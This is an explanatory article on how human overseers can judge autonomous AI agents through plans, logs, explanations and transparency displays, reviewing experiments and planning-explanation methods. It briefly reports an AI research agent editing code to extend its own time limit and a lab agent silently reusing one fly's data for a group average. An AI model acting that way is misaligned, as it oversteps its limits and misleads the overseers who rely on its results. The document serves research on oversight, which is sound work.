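# Making an autonomous agent's reasoning and plans readable for the people who oversee it

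## What a person overseeing an agent has to find out

An autonomous agent is a system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through tools, software or machines. Its overseer is the person who must judge its conduct and may approve, correct or stop it. Overseers work from representations of the agent's goals, reasons, plans or actions, such as a list of intended steps, a written justification, a log, a summary or a projected route on a map, and rarely examine its computation directly. Research on such representations is older than today's language models. Expert systems of the 1980s could replay the chain of inferences behind a conclusion, and in the 2010s US Army researchers designed displays for people supervising robots. Much current work concerns agents that run on large language models. These agents are harder to oversee because they decide for themselves how to pursue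 a loosely worded goal.

### From a goal to a trace

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a system that works on a task in a continuing loop with its environment, in which it perceives, maintains a state, decides, acts and adjusts to the outcome. A robot that follows symbolic rules can meet this definition, as can a language model, but a fixed script that never revises its behaviour does not.

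A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent through tool calling, in which it emits text in a prescribed format that names an action, such as running a command or querying a database. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the action within the permissions the user has granted. In each turn of this short loop, according to *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), the harness assembles everything the model will read, the model chooses one action, and the harness performs it and adds the outcome to the material for the next turn. The task ends when the model replies without naming a tool. In the vocabulary of *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a run is one pass from the first prompt to the final answer, and the trace is the record of its messages, tool calls and results. The trace also includes the model's reasoning text if the system keeps it.

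An agent can run this loop without a plan, meaning a set of intended steps with the conditions and expected results of each. Many agents write one anyway, but it is only more text in the context, and the model may depart from it as soon as a tool returns an error. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) call the distance between what a user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. This gap arises when an agent misreads the goal and makes a bad plan, or when it carries out a sound plan badly. The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research, is an example of the second kind. When its experiments ran past the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

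The first kind is harder to see. Suppose a company tells an agent to delete inactive customer accounts but doesn't define "inactive". The agent takes it to mean no login for 12 months, queries the database for accounts that match, and prepares to delete them. But some of those customers pay a yearly fee and have had no reason to log in, and the company does not want to lose them.

After that first interpretation, the agent may write a correct query, delete the accounts successfully, and report that all inactive accounts are gone, which would be true by its own definition. An overseer who checks only whether each step worked will find nothing wrong. The mistake may also be permanent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency stop switches and rollbacks can fail as safeguards when an agent's actions are irreversible.

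### Agents that store their reasons

Some older agents would have made the 12-month rule easy to find. In the belief-desire-intention design, the program stores its beliefs about the world, its goals and the plans it has committed to as separate symbolic items, and it chooses actions by reasoning over them. A log records these items along with the actions. When someone asks why the agent did something, a procedure searches the log and returns the beliefs and goals behind the action. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the two kinds of answer with a boy who opens a window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. A deletion agent of this type would store its definition of "inactive" as an explicit rule, so the overseer could look it up and know that it was the only rule used to select the accounts.

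In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) argues that an explanation should give real insight into why the agent acted, and that a plausible story put together afterwards does not count. On his account, opaque policies learned from large training sets cannot meet this standard. He says the agent has to generate a record, as it plans, of the alternatives it considered and how it ranked them. It then has to store that record, retrieve the part relevant to a given question, and communicate it with no more detail than the question needs.

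Symbolic explanation methods also have drawbacks. Sado and colleagues found that most of them fit one domain and transfer poorly to others, and that they commonly depend on hand-written knowledge or stored logs of the agent's internal states.

The harness can easily log every message a language-model agent produces, but the agent has no separate place where it keeps its beliefs and goals. Its working definition of "inactive", for example, might appear in a written plan, in its chain of thought (the step-by-step text a language model writes before it answers or acts), or only in the database query, as a date comparison. If the overseer asks afterwards why the agent acted as it did, the model writes new text, and only experiments can establish whether such text gives the real cause.

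### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish oversight from control. They use "control" for measures that act before or during the system's activity to prevent failures, and "oversight" for measures that either come after the fact or belong to policy and governance. Oversight mostly detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives against future ones. For example, a database permission that blocks the deletion of any account with a current subscription would be control, while a monthly review of deleted accounts would be oversight.

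Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use "oversight" more widely in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as deliberate activity to mitigate the risks of an AI system, in which people both monitor the system and intervene, and they measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. On this definition, a manager who reads the deletion plan and refuses it is overseeing the agent. The wider sense fits the overseer's job better, since the same person may well approve the plan, watch the run and read the trace. Manheim and Homewood's distinction still matters, though, because they point out that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some means of control behind it. For example, a readable warning about the yearly subscribers can protect them only if someone is able to halt the deletion.

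Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight of agents:

- knowledge of what the system can and cannot do
- observation of its actions, including intermediate steps and assumptions
- control over its behaviour, for instance through limits on tools and data
- timely intervention when something fails

The fourth depends on the other three. In the deletion case, the overseer has to know that agents fill gaps in vague instructions without asking. She has to see the 12-month rule, or at least the accounts it selects. She also needs a setting that makes the agent wait for approval, and she has to use it before the records are deleted. Passi and Singh observed that builders tend to supply intervention, and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. A "Delete these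 accounts?" prompt lets the overseer refuse but doesn't give her the information she needs to decide whether she should.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a rival list of requirements: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power rules out people who can only watch, including anyone whose stop button does not work. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would avert it. These two requirements largely agree with Passi and Singh's conditions. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the state of the overseer, which Passi and Singh leave in the background. Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the work so uneventful that their attention drifts, whatever is on the screen, and an overseer whose employer rewards quick approvals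 may not want to find a problem.

A better display can improve overseers' knowledge and observation and save them time, but it cannot give them authority or motive. If a new display doesn't lead to better decisions, the display may not be at fault.

Gaube and colleagues divide the monitoring side further, asking whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether she interprets it correctly. Each can fail separately in the deletion case. The plan might contain no billing data. It might list billing status in the last column of a very long table, where she could miss it. Or she might see the status and assume that the fees are old debts. Adding information to the display fixes only the first problem.

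### Before, during and after the action

Passi and Singh distinguish three practices by when they happen. Steering comes before the run, when the user sets limits, supplies context and revises the plan with the agent. Real-time monitoring happens while the agent works. Post-hoc auditing happens after the agent has finished and involves reconstructing what it did.

The same information is less useful the later the overseer gets it. If she learns about the 12-month rule beforehand, she can change one line so that "inactive" means no login and no payment. Partway through, she can save the accounts that remain. Afterwards, she needs a backup and may have to apologize to customers. Steering the agent takes effort, however. With too little guidance the agent has to guess, but if the user must spell out every detail, there is little point in delegating. When monitoring a run, the overseer has to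 understand what is happening faster than the harm develops. An audit allows more time, but according to Manheim and Homewood, its main limit is whether anyone can still reverse or repair what happened.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposes what a display should contain for people who work with military robots and planning software. Its model, usually called SAT, starts from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these into three levels of information about an agent. They treat transparency as a quality of the interface, measured by how well it lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future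 plans and reasoning.

| SAT level | Information for the overseer | In the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the agent is doing | Current state, goals, intentions, proposed actions | It is about to delete the accounts on a list |
| 2. Why | Reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account | It counts an account as inactive after 12 months without a login |
| 3. What it expects | Predicted consequences, chance of success, uncertainty about the prediction | It expects a smaller database and few complaints, but has no data on why these customers stopped logging in |

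The levels do not build on one another as Endsley's do. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, levels 1 and 3. Uncertainty was originally part of level 3. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews later experiments that also tested it as a separate addition to the display. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase the operator's workload, but not always to increase trust. If the agent is unreliable, more information about it should make the operator trust it less, which they regarded as a success.

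Level 2 is meant to expose bad reasoning. In the 2018 article's example, a planning agent reports three constraints behind its plan. The operator knows that one of them does not matter and tells the agent to ignore it. Without the display, nobody would have realised that the plan was worse than it needed to be.

The deletion case is harder because the agent has left out a constraint. A display of its reasoning lists only what it considered, so the overseer has to notice that yearly fees are missing. Level 3 may not help either, because an agent that never looked at the billing records has no basis for predicting lost revenue and may report high confidence that nothing will go wrong. The agent can report all three levels completely and honestly without revealing the error. To catch it, the overseer needs either their own knowledge of the business or a display that shows billing status next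 to each account, whether or not the agent used that information.

### Readable, faithful and useful

A representation is readable if its intended overseer can understand it in the time available. It is faithful if it reports what actually produced the agent's behaviour, and useful for a decision if it helps the overseer decide correctly. In practice, a representation can have some of these properties without the others. People easily confuse them because a clear explanation feels true and a true one seems bound to help.

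A raw log can be accurate but too long for a person to follow easily. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. A person could state the task in two sentences, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to complete it. Anyone checking how they reached the answer would have had 7,230 words of log to read.

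A system that Sado and colleagues review has the opposite failure. Its designers recorded people thinking aloud as they played the video game Frogger, then trained a neural network on those comments to produce similar ones for an agent playing the same game. The network produces a readable reason for each move, of the kind a human player might give. But the agent did not choose its moves for those reasons, so an overseer who relied on them to predict its next mistake could be badly misled.

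A representation can also be readable and faithful without helping the overseer. Suppose an agent writes, "I will delete every account with no login for 12 months," and this is the rule it actually applies. An overseer who does not know that some customers pay yearly and seldom log in will approve the plan. She would not approve it if she saw how many current subscribers were on the deletion list, although that count contains nothing about the agent's reasoning.

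Faithfulness is not always necessary for a good decision, but it is when the method matters as well as the result. In a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent produced an acceptable average for a group of flies by using one fly's data for all of them, and nobody could have told this from the output alone.

Overseers are poor judges of which of these properties they are getting. Sado and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal, which found that explanations people considered good did not necessarily help them predict what a system would do.

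## Testing whether a representation improves an overseer's decisions

Researchers test whether a representation helps by looking at the decisions people make when they use it. In a typical experiment, people accept or refuse a series of proposals from an agent, some right and some wrong. The experimenters, who know the right answers in advance, vary what the display shows about the agent and compare the decisions. Most of this work simulates robot vehicles, aircraft or industrial plants, and it comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers in this field use "transparency" to mean how much a display reveals about an agent's workings, and many build their displays from the three SAT levels.

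### Scoring the decisions

We can classify an overseer's decisions using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is a right proposal. Accepting a right proposal is a hit, and refusing one is a miss. Accepting a wrong proposal is a false alarm, and refusing one is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of right proposals the overseer accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong proposals she refuses.

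Overall accuracy can hide the difference between an overseer's hit rate and her correct rejection rate. If an agent is right 95 times in 100, an overseer who approves everything unread is also right 95 times in 100. Her hit rate is 100%, but her correct rejection rate is zero.

Researchers combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, which expresses how well a person tells right proposals from wrong ones:

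d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is one minus the correct rejection rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who accepts 90% of right proposals and 90% of wrong ones has a d′ of zero, because her answers do not depend on whether the proposal is right. A companion measure, response bias, expresses how readily she accepts proposals in general:

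c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means that she leans towards accepting. The overseer in the last example has a c of about −1.3.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, lowers the correct rejection rate and pushes c below zero. It leads people to follow wrong advice, which human factors researchers call misuse. They call the opposite failure, rejecting right advice, disuse. An explanation that makes people suspicious of everything would reduce misuse but increase disuse, without improving d′.

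Most experiments also measure decision time and workload, since overseers may not read a display that takes too much effort. Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire, though some track eye movements or give participants a second task and measure how much their performance on it drops. To measure situation awareness, experimenters can use a method called SAGAT, in which they pause the simulation and ask participants what the agent is doing, why, and what will happen next. In SART, which is easier to run, participants rate their own awareness.

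### Why ratings cannot replace decisions

The two awareness measures can disagree. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, including one that used both measures. In that experiment, a more transparent display improved awareness as measured by the questions but had no effect on the self-ratings. The reviewers suggest that the self-ratings (SART) may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than awareness itself. According to Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*, people who use automated driving systems overestimate their awareness and readiness to respond, yet they recognise hazards more slowly than people who are driving for themselves.

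Ratings of usefulness have a similar weakness. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested a display for managing unmanned vehicles and found that when the display included the agent's uncertainty, operators' performance rose but perceived usability appeared to drop. A designer who relied on the ratings would have removed the uncertainty information.

Trust is also a poor substitute, because people can trust a system and still not act on its advice. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether to close a school because of snow. They received advice from an automated forecast that was right either 70% or 90% of the time, with or without the raw data behind it. Participants reported high trust in all conditions, but they tended to follow the more reliable forecast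 less often than they should have. Short also cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which a rise in reliability increased trust about twice as much as it increased dependence on the automation.

A higher trust score is not an improvement when the agent is unreliable. Trust ratings can help explain why people made their decisions, but evaluators have to examine the decisions themselves to tell whether they were right.

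### Accepting good advice and refusing bad advice

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. A vehicle's merit depended on its travel time, its fuel consumption and how easily others could discover it. The importance of each factor varied by mission, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's score. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other, Plan B. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions, and students learned after each mission whether it had been right.

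Every student did 100 missions with a less transparent display and 100 with a more transparent one, in an order that varied between students. The less transparent display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each of the three qualities. The more transparent one added bar graphs of its calculated scores, with a symbol for each condition it had taken into account and the amount it had added or subtracted. When the Recommender went wrong, it had either overlooked a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. Students could see either error on the more transparent display, because a symbol on the map would be missing from the graph or the number beside a symbol would be wrong.

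With the more transparent display, the hit rate rose from about 0.86 to 0.91. The correct rejection rate went from 0.72 to 0.73, a difference well within chance. (One of the paper's tables prints the two hit rates the wrong way round, but its text and its more detailed table agree on the direction.) For 100 proposals, of which 75 are right, these rates work out as follows:

| Outcome per 100 proposals | Less transparent display | More transparent display |
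|---|---|---|
| Right proposal, accepted | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Right proposal, refused | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Wrong proposal, refused | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Wrong proposal, accepted | 7.0 | 6.8 |

With the fuller display, the students made about four more right decisions per 100, nearly all of them acceptances of good advice. The number of wrong approvals hardly changed, and the students still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the proposals were plans to delete customer accounts, a needless refusal might delay the work by an afternoon, while each wrong approval could lose paying customers.

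The signal-detection measures help explain this. The students became better at telling right proposals from wrong ones, with average sensitivity (d′) rising from 1.81 to 2.15. They also became more willing to agree, with c moving from −0.25 to −0.39. Better discrimination should raise both hits and correct rejections, while greater willingness to agree raises hits but lowers correct rejections. On wrong proposals, the two changes almost cancelled out. If c had not changed, the formulas imply that the same gain in d′ would have raised correct rejections by about five percentage points.

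The students had reason to lean towards agreement. When an adviser is right three times in four and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person with the students' d′ gets the most decisions right at a c of about −0.5 to −0.6, which is further towards agreement than the students leaned. They had a cash incentive to perform well and faced no special penalty for accepting a bad plan. An experiment that rewards overall accuracy can therefore encourage behaviour that would be dangerous in settings where wrong approvals do most of the harm.

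People approved almost as many bad plans with the fuller display as before, but a designer who saw only the usual secondary measures would have no reason to suspect this, because those measures all improved. Correct decisions took 10.7 seconds on average instead of 11.7, and reported workload fell slightly. Trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 on a five-point scale, and usability ratings also rose.

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether the Recommender should state its confidence. About half of the students saw on each mission that it was either "highly" confident, which they had learned meant 90%, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60%. Seeing these labels made no difference to their overall results. However, they refused 74% of the wrong proposals with the lower label and only 64% of those with the higher one, while their hit rate was 87% with the lower label and 91% with the higher one.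 Sensitivity did not differ reliably between the two labels, so the students were more suspicious of proposals with the lower label but no better at finding the errors in them. This is worrying for proposals that are confidently wrong, as the deletion agent's could be.

### When more information improved refusals

An earlier experiment had a much better result. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as backup. Each person did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent's first choice was wrong on three of each eight. The basic display showed only the plan. The next added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of the vehicles, and the fullest also added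 its uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that showing the agent's reasons raised the hit rate by 11 percentage points, to 87%, and the correct rejection rate by 12 points, to 67%. Showing its uncertainty as well raised the hit rate only slightly, to 89%, but raised correct rejections to 81%. With both, the number of wrong plans that people accepted would have fallen from about 17 to 7 in every 100 proposals at this agent's error rate. Response times and workload did not increase.

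Mercado's result probably differs from the 2024 result partly because the errors were of different kinds. In Mercado's experiment, the explanation of the agent's reasoning was always accurate, and the agent went wrong because of facts outside that explanation, such as the commander's intentions. Participants received these facts in messages, so they could compare the agent's reasons with them. The students in the 2024 experiment had under 25 seconds to find a mistake in the reasoning itself by checking symbols and sums against a map. Mercado's figures are also less precise for each person. With three wrong plans per level, a person's correct rejection rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The 2024 experiment had 25 wrong proposals for each display.

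Extra detail can also undo the benefit of an explanation. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent suggested route changes. Participants accepted fewer incorrect suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When the display also showed the age of the report behind that reason, the number they accepted rose again to a level not reliably different from when the agent gave no reason. Wright and colleagues thought the report's age created ambiguity. For example, an operator who reads that the fog report is an hour old still has to guess whether the fog has lifted.

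The improvement in refusals seems to be the less common result. Tatasciore and colleagues point to two earlier studies from their own group in which transparency raised agreement with the advice, and mostly helped people accept it when it was right. In a third study, by Bhaskara and others in 2021, transparency lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity. The reliability people expect from the agent may also matter. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and others told participants before each block of missions how reliable the automation would be. More transparency improved correct rejections when people expected low reliability, but it did not stop them from following bad advice when they expected high reliability. The experimenters suspected that people who expected good advice did not check the explanation closely enough.

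### Supervising a process

Overseers do more than accept or refuse single proposals. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed operating crews supervised a whole nuclear power plant in full simulators. Most other researchers have relied on students or members of the public.

The first two experiments studied the automation of individual components, such as controllers and protection systems. Operators usually see little of what these do. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the component on the plant display and added detailed views and spoken messages. With it, crews responded faster to upsets, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and reported less workload. Their rated situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the spoken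 messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, including a cold start-up of the plant, and the crew had to watch and step in when needed. This is the closest of the three to overseeing an autonomous agent. Crews in the transparent condition had two extra displays showing the current step, any alerts, past activities and upcoming actions. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that the displays made no difference to workload, situation awareness or the achievement of goals. Crews with the displays were worse at detecting deviations in the plant and verified less information.

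In the reviewers' explanation, operators had to watch the plant and the agent at once, and the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The experiments cannot confirm this, because the third one changed both the type of automation and where the information appeared. The same details might have helped on the main plant display. But the result does show that an accurate account of an agent's activity can distract an overseer from what the agent is acting on.

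Across their 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues found that the effect of transparency depended on the kind of task. When people responded to proposals, transparency generally improved their decisions without adding to their workload. When they supervised automation and could intervene, the trend was also positive, except in the third nuclear experiment and a study in which people supervised a robot on a track. When they only monitored, there was no clear pattern, partly because monitoring alone gives little performance to measure. The evidence is limited in places. Twelve of the studies used participants who were not experts in the task, samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and only five studies measured awareness, workload and performance together.

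### Why the reviews disagree

A larger meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) was strongly favourable to transparency. Short reports its effect sizes. Transparency reduced errors overall (−0.99), but it reduced them less when the automation failed (−0.44), which is when an overseer is most needed, than when it worked normally (−1.02). It also increased people's dependence on the automation more during failures (0.92) than in routine work (0.22).

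Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, reached a more sceptical conclusion by making stricter comparisons. She found 46 eligible randomised controlled experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. For the analysis most relevant to display design, she used only the ten experiments that compared displays with and without one added type of information about the automation. She averaged their standardised effect sizes with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she writes that these ten studies do not show that transparency improves performance on average.

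In her own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing, with advice from a machine-learning model. They saw which measurements had weighed most in the model's prediction, the rules it had followed, or both. She also found no evidence that these explanations improved the students' performance, their trust or their decisions about when to rely on the model.

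These findings are compatible with the favourable ones. An average effect indistinguishable from zero may come from ten displays that do nothing, or from some that help a great deal and others that do harm. With only ten studies, even a moderate average benefit could go undetected. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that researchers had left null results unpublished, which would tend to make transparency look better than it is.

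Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, examined attempts to validate the SAT model and found that researchers had filled its levels with different content, sometimes even within one design. One experiment on "level 3" might add a forecast of fuel use and another a warning about fog, so we would learn little about the effect of either by pooling their results.

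The benefit of transparency can also depend on the person overseeing the system. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants a vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency and measured their capacity to control their attention. Transparency made decisions more accurate for people with a higher capacity but did not benefit those with a lower one. A study with mostly low-capacity participants could therefore miss the benefit of a display that works well for people with a higher capacity.

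The same laboratory can get different results from the same task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two further vehicle studies in which the more transparent display saved time but did not improve accuracy. When the researchers pooled all their group's work with that task, they did find a gain in accuracy. They also let participants choose how much to see. Participants asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions. They asked for it more often when a mission seemed hard, but no more often when the stakes were higher, and the choice did not improve their decisions.

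Transparency can help overseers, but its average effect is a poor predictor of whether a particular display will help. Anyone who wants to rely on a new representation has to test it with the people who will use it, on the tasks they will use it for.

### A test for a new representation

The experiments suggest a test for a company that wants to know whether its managers make better decisions when the account-deletion agent explains its plans. The testers first collect realistic plans and plant errors in some of them. The errors should include mistakes in the reasoning, such as a query with the wrong date, and omissions that only a knowledgeable manager would notice, such as leaving out the customers who pay yearly. Mercado's results and the 2024 results differ so much that success with one kind of error is weak evidence of success with the other.

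The test also needs plenty of correct plans, because without them a manager who refused everything would get a perfect score. Some of the correct plans should contain a harmless mistake in the explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues did this on 10% of the missions where the Recommender was right, so that students who rejected every plan in which they spotted a mistake would get some decisions wrong.

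Each manager then judges some plans with the explanation and some without it. Half of the managers start with the explanation and half start without it. The two sets of plans should be equally hard. A third set, in which managers do the task without the agent, would also be useful. When the 2024 students practiced unaided, they chose the right vehicle 82 to 84% of the time, about as often as they later did with the Recommender and the less transparent display. The comparison is rough because they practiced first, when they had the least experience, but the advice may mainly have saved them time.

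Testers should record how long every decision takes, including the wrong ones, and let managers work under their normal deadlines and interruptions. If a manager needs three minutes to read the explanation, a fair test compares that manager with one who spends three minutes looking through the account records instead.

The hardest choice is how many errors to plant. Frequent errors give more data, but they also keep people alert, and Gegoff's 2023 experiment suggests that an explanation may stop helping with refusals once people expect the agent to be right. If a quarter of the plans are wrong, a test needs 100 plans to give 25 chances for a correct rejection, but it would need 1,250 if the error rate matched that of a real agent that errs 2% of the time. A practical compromise is to run a short test with frequent errors, then a longer one with a few errors planted in the managers' ordinary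 work.

The results should include the hit rate, the correct rejection rate, d′ and c, each reported separately for every manager and for the group. Before the test starts, the company should also decide how many needless refusals it would tolerate to prevent one wrongful deletion. Otherwise, a display that only makes managers more willing to agree may pass the test on overall accuracy alone.

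## Judging a plan before the agent carries it out

The form in which an agent writes its plan affects how easily an overseer can find mistakes in it. Traditional planning programs use a formal notation that software can check. Agents built on language models usually write a to-do list in ordinary prose, which is easier to read, but software can check it only in part.

### Formal plans and prose plans

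*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition from classical planning, in which a formal plan is defined relative to a model of the task. The model has a set of facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before it can happen) and effects (facts it makes true or false). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which every goal fact is true.

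Suppose the account-deletion agent's goal consists of two facts: the inactive accounts are gone, and the finance staff can open the old invoices. The staff can already open the invoices at the start, and each action adds 1 to the plan's length.

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export invoices | Invoices available | Invoice file exists | |
| Delete accounts | | Accounts gone | Invoices available |
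| Load invoice file into finance archive | Invoice file exists | Invoices available | |

The agent plans to export the invoices, delete the accounts and load the file, at a total cost of 3. A program can check the plan by going through the steps in order, confirming that each step's preconditions hold, updating the facts after each step, and comparing the final state with the goal. Swapping the first two steps would make the check fail, because deleting the accounts would leave no invoices to export. A planner can also prove that no plan has a lower total cost.

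These proofs apply only to the model. The table has no entry for customers who pay yearly, so a plan that deletes those customers passes every check.

A language-model agent might write the same plan this way: "Identify inactive accounts, export their invoices, delete the accounts, then load the invoices into the archive." Software can check that the tools for these steps exist and that the agent has permission to use them. If a step includes a test with an expected result, software can run the test after the step is done. But the text does not define what must be true before the deletion, so no program can prove that the plan achieves its goal. A second language model could review the plan and might well notice a problem, but its approval would not prove that the plan works.

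People may be able to build a formal model for an agent that was made without one. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, propose that people first supply the vocabulary by labelling examples of situations in which a fact is true. A program then learns to recognise those facts, samples the agent's experience, and infers the preconditions and effects of the agent's actions. In their example, from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an observer might ask why the agent jumped over a skull. An agent that works on pixels may have no concept of a skull, but the inferred model can supply the rule that the character dies if he touches one without a sword.

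This method is better at showing that a plan beats an alternative than at showing how the agent arrived at it, so the explanation may not reflect the agent's actual reasoning. Sreedharan and Kambhampati also warn that an inaccurate model could give people false beliefs about the task and the agent.

### Correcting the overseer's model

The overseer reads the three-step plan and wonders why it includes exporting invoices. She thinks deleting an account leaves its invoices intact. If she were right, deletion alone would reach the goal in one step, and the other two steps would be unnecessary.

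Chakraborti and colleagues call this a model reconciliation problem. The plan looks wrong because the overseer's model of the task differs from the agent's, and an explanation consists of corrections to her model. Call the agent's model A and the overseer's model H. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and let C\*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. An explanation is needed when

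C(π, A) = C\*(A) but C(π, H) > C\*(H)

In the example, the plan costs 3 in both models, but the cheapest plan costs 3 in A and only 1 in H. A complete explanation changes H into a corrected model H′ in which the agent's plan is the best available:

C(π, H′) = C\*(H′)

Every change must bring H closer to A, so the agent cannot invent a convenient fact. Among the complete explanations, the agent looks for the one with the fewest changes. If Γ(M) is the list of all the individual statements in a model, it minimises

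|Γ(H′) Δ Γ(H)|

where Δ picks out the statements that appear in one list but not the other. In our case one correction is enough: "Deleting an account also erases its invoices." Once the overseer knows this, she can see why the export has to come first.

To find the smallest explanation, a program searches through possible versions of the overseer's model. It starts with H and uses a planner to find the best plan. If that plan is better than the agent's, the program tries every single correction, then every pair, and so on, rerunning the planner each time. It stops at the first model in which the agent's plan is optimal. To save time, it first tries corrections that concern actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the overseer would expect.

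A minimal explanation can become insufficient when the overseer learns something else. Suppose the system blocks account deletion without a recent backup, and the export tool makes one automatically, but the overseer knows neither fact. After learning that deletion erases invoices, she is satisfied with the plan. Then a colleague mentions the backup rule, and the plan seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction to the overseer's beliefs can make the plan look wrong again. Here the shortest monotonic explanation is that deletion erases invoices and the export makes a backup.

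They tested the search on standard planning puzzles, with "human" models they made by randomly removing preconditions and effects. In two of the three puzzle types, the models differed in ten places and a minimal explanation needed only one to three corrections. In the third, the models differed in five places and the explanation needed four or five corrections. The search slowed sharply as the models diverged. It took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten.

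No people took part in those tests, and the method assumes that the agent already has an accurate copy of the overseer's model and that she can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. The shortest explanation may also not be the best one to give her. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), several explanations can be equally short, and people do not value them equally. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the person instead asks "why not that?" and the planner adds the suggestion as a constraint.

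For oversight, the more serious difficulty is that every correction brings the overseer's model closer to the agent's, even when the agent is wrong. The invoice explanation is true, but it could persuade the overseer to approve a plan that deletes paying customers. The method could also expose that mistake. If the agent's version of her model included keeping current subscribers as part of the goal, the search might propose removing it, and the explanation would read "The goal does not include keeping current subscribers." She would then know what to fix. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to respond to an explanation by asking for a change to the agent's model.

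### Choosing a plan that people expect

The agent can instead choose a plan that needs no explanation. Researchers call behaviour explicable when it matches what the observer expects, and legible when it reveals the agent's goal early. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats these as alternatives to explanation, since the agent can either conform to people's expectations or try to change them by explaining itself.

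To find an explicable plan, the agent looks for a plan π that reaches the goal in its own model and has a cost close to C\*(H) in the overseer's model. Sometimes no such plan exists. For example, the overseer expects only a deletion, which would destroy the invoices. In other cases, an explicable plan exists but is less efficient. If the overseer is used to seeing a full database backup before any deletion, the agent could make one and recover the invoices from it. She would recognise the procedure, but it might take hours, while the export takes minutes.

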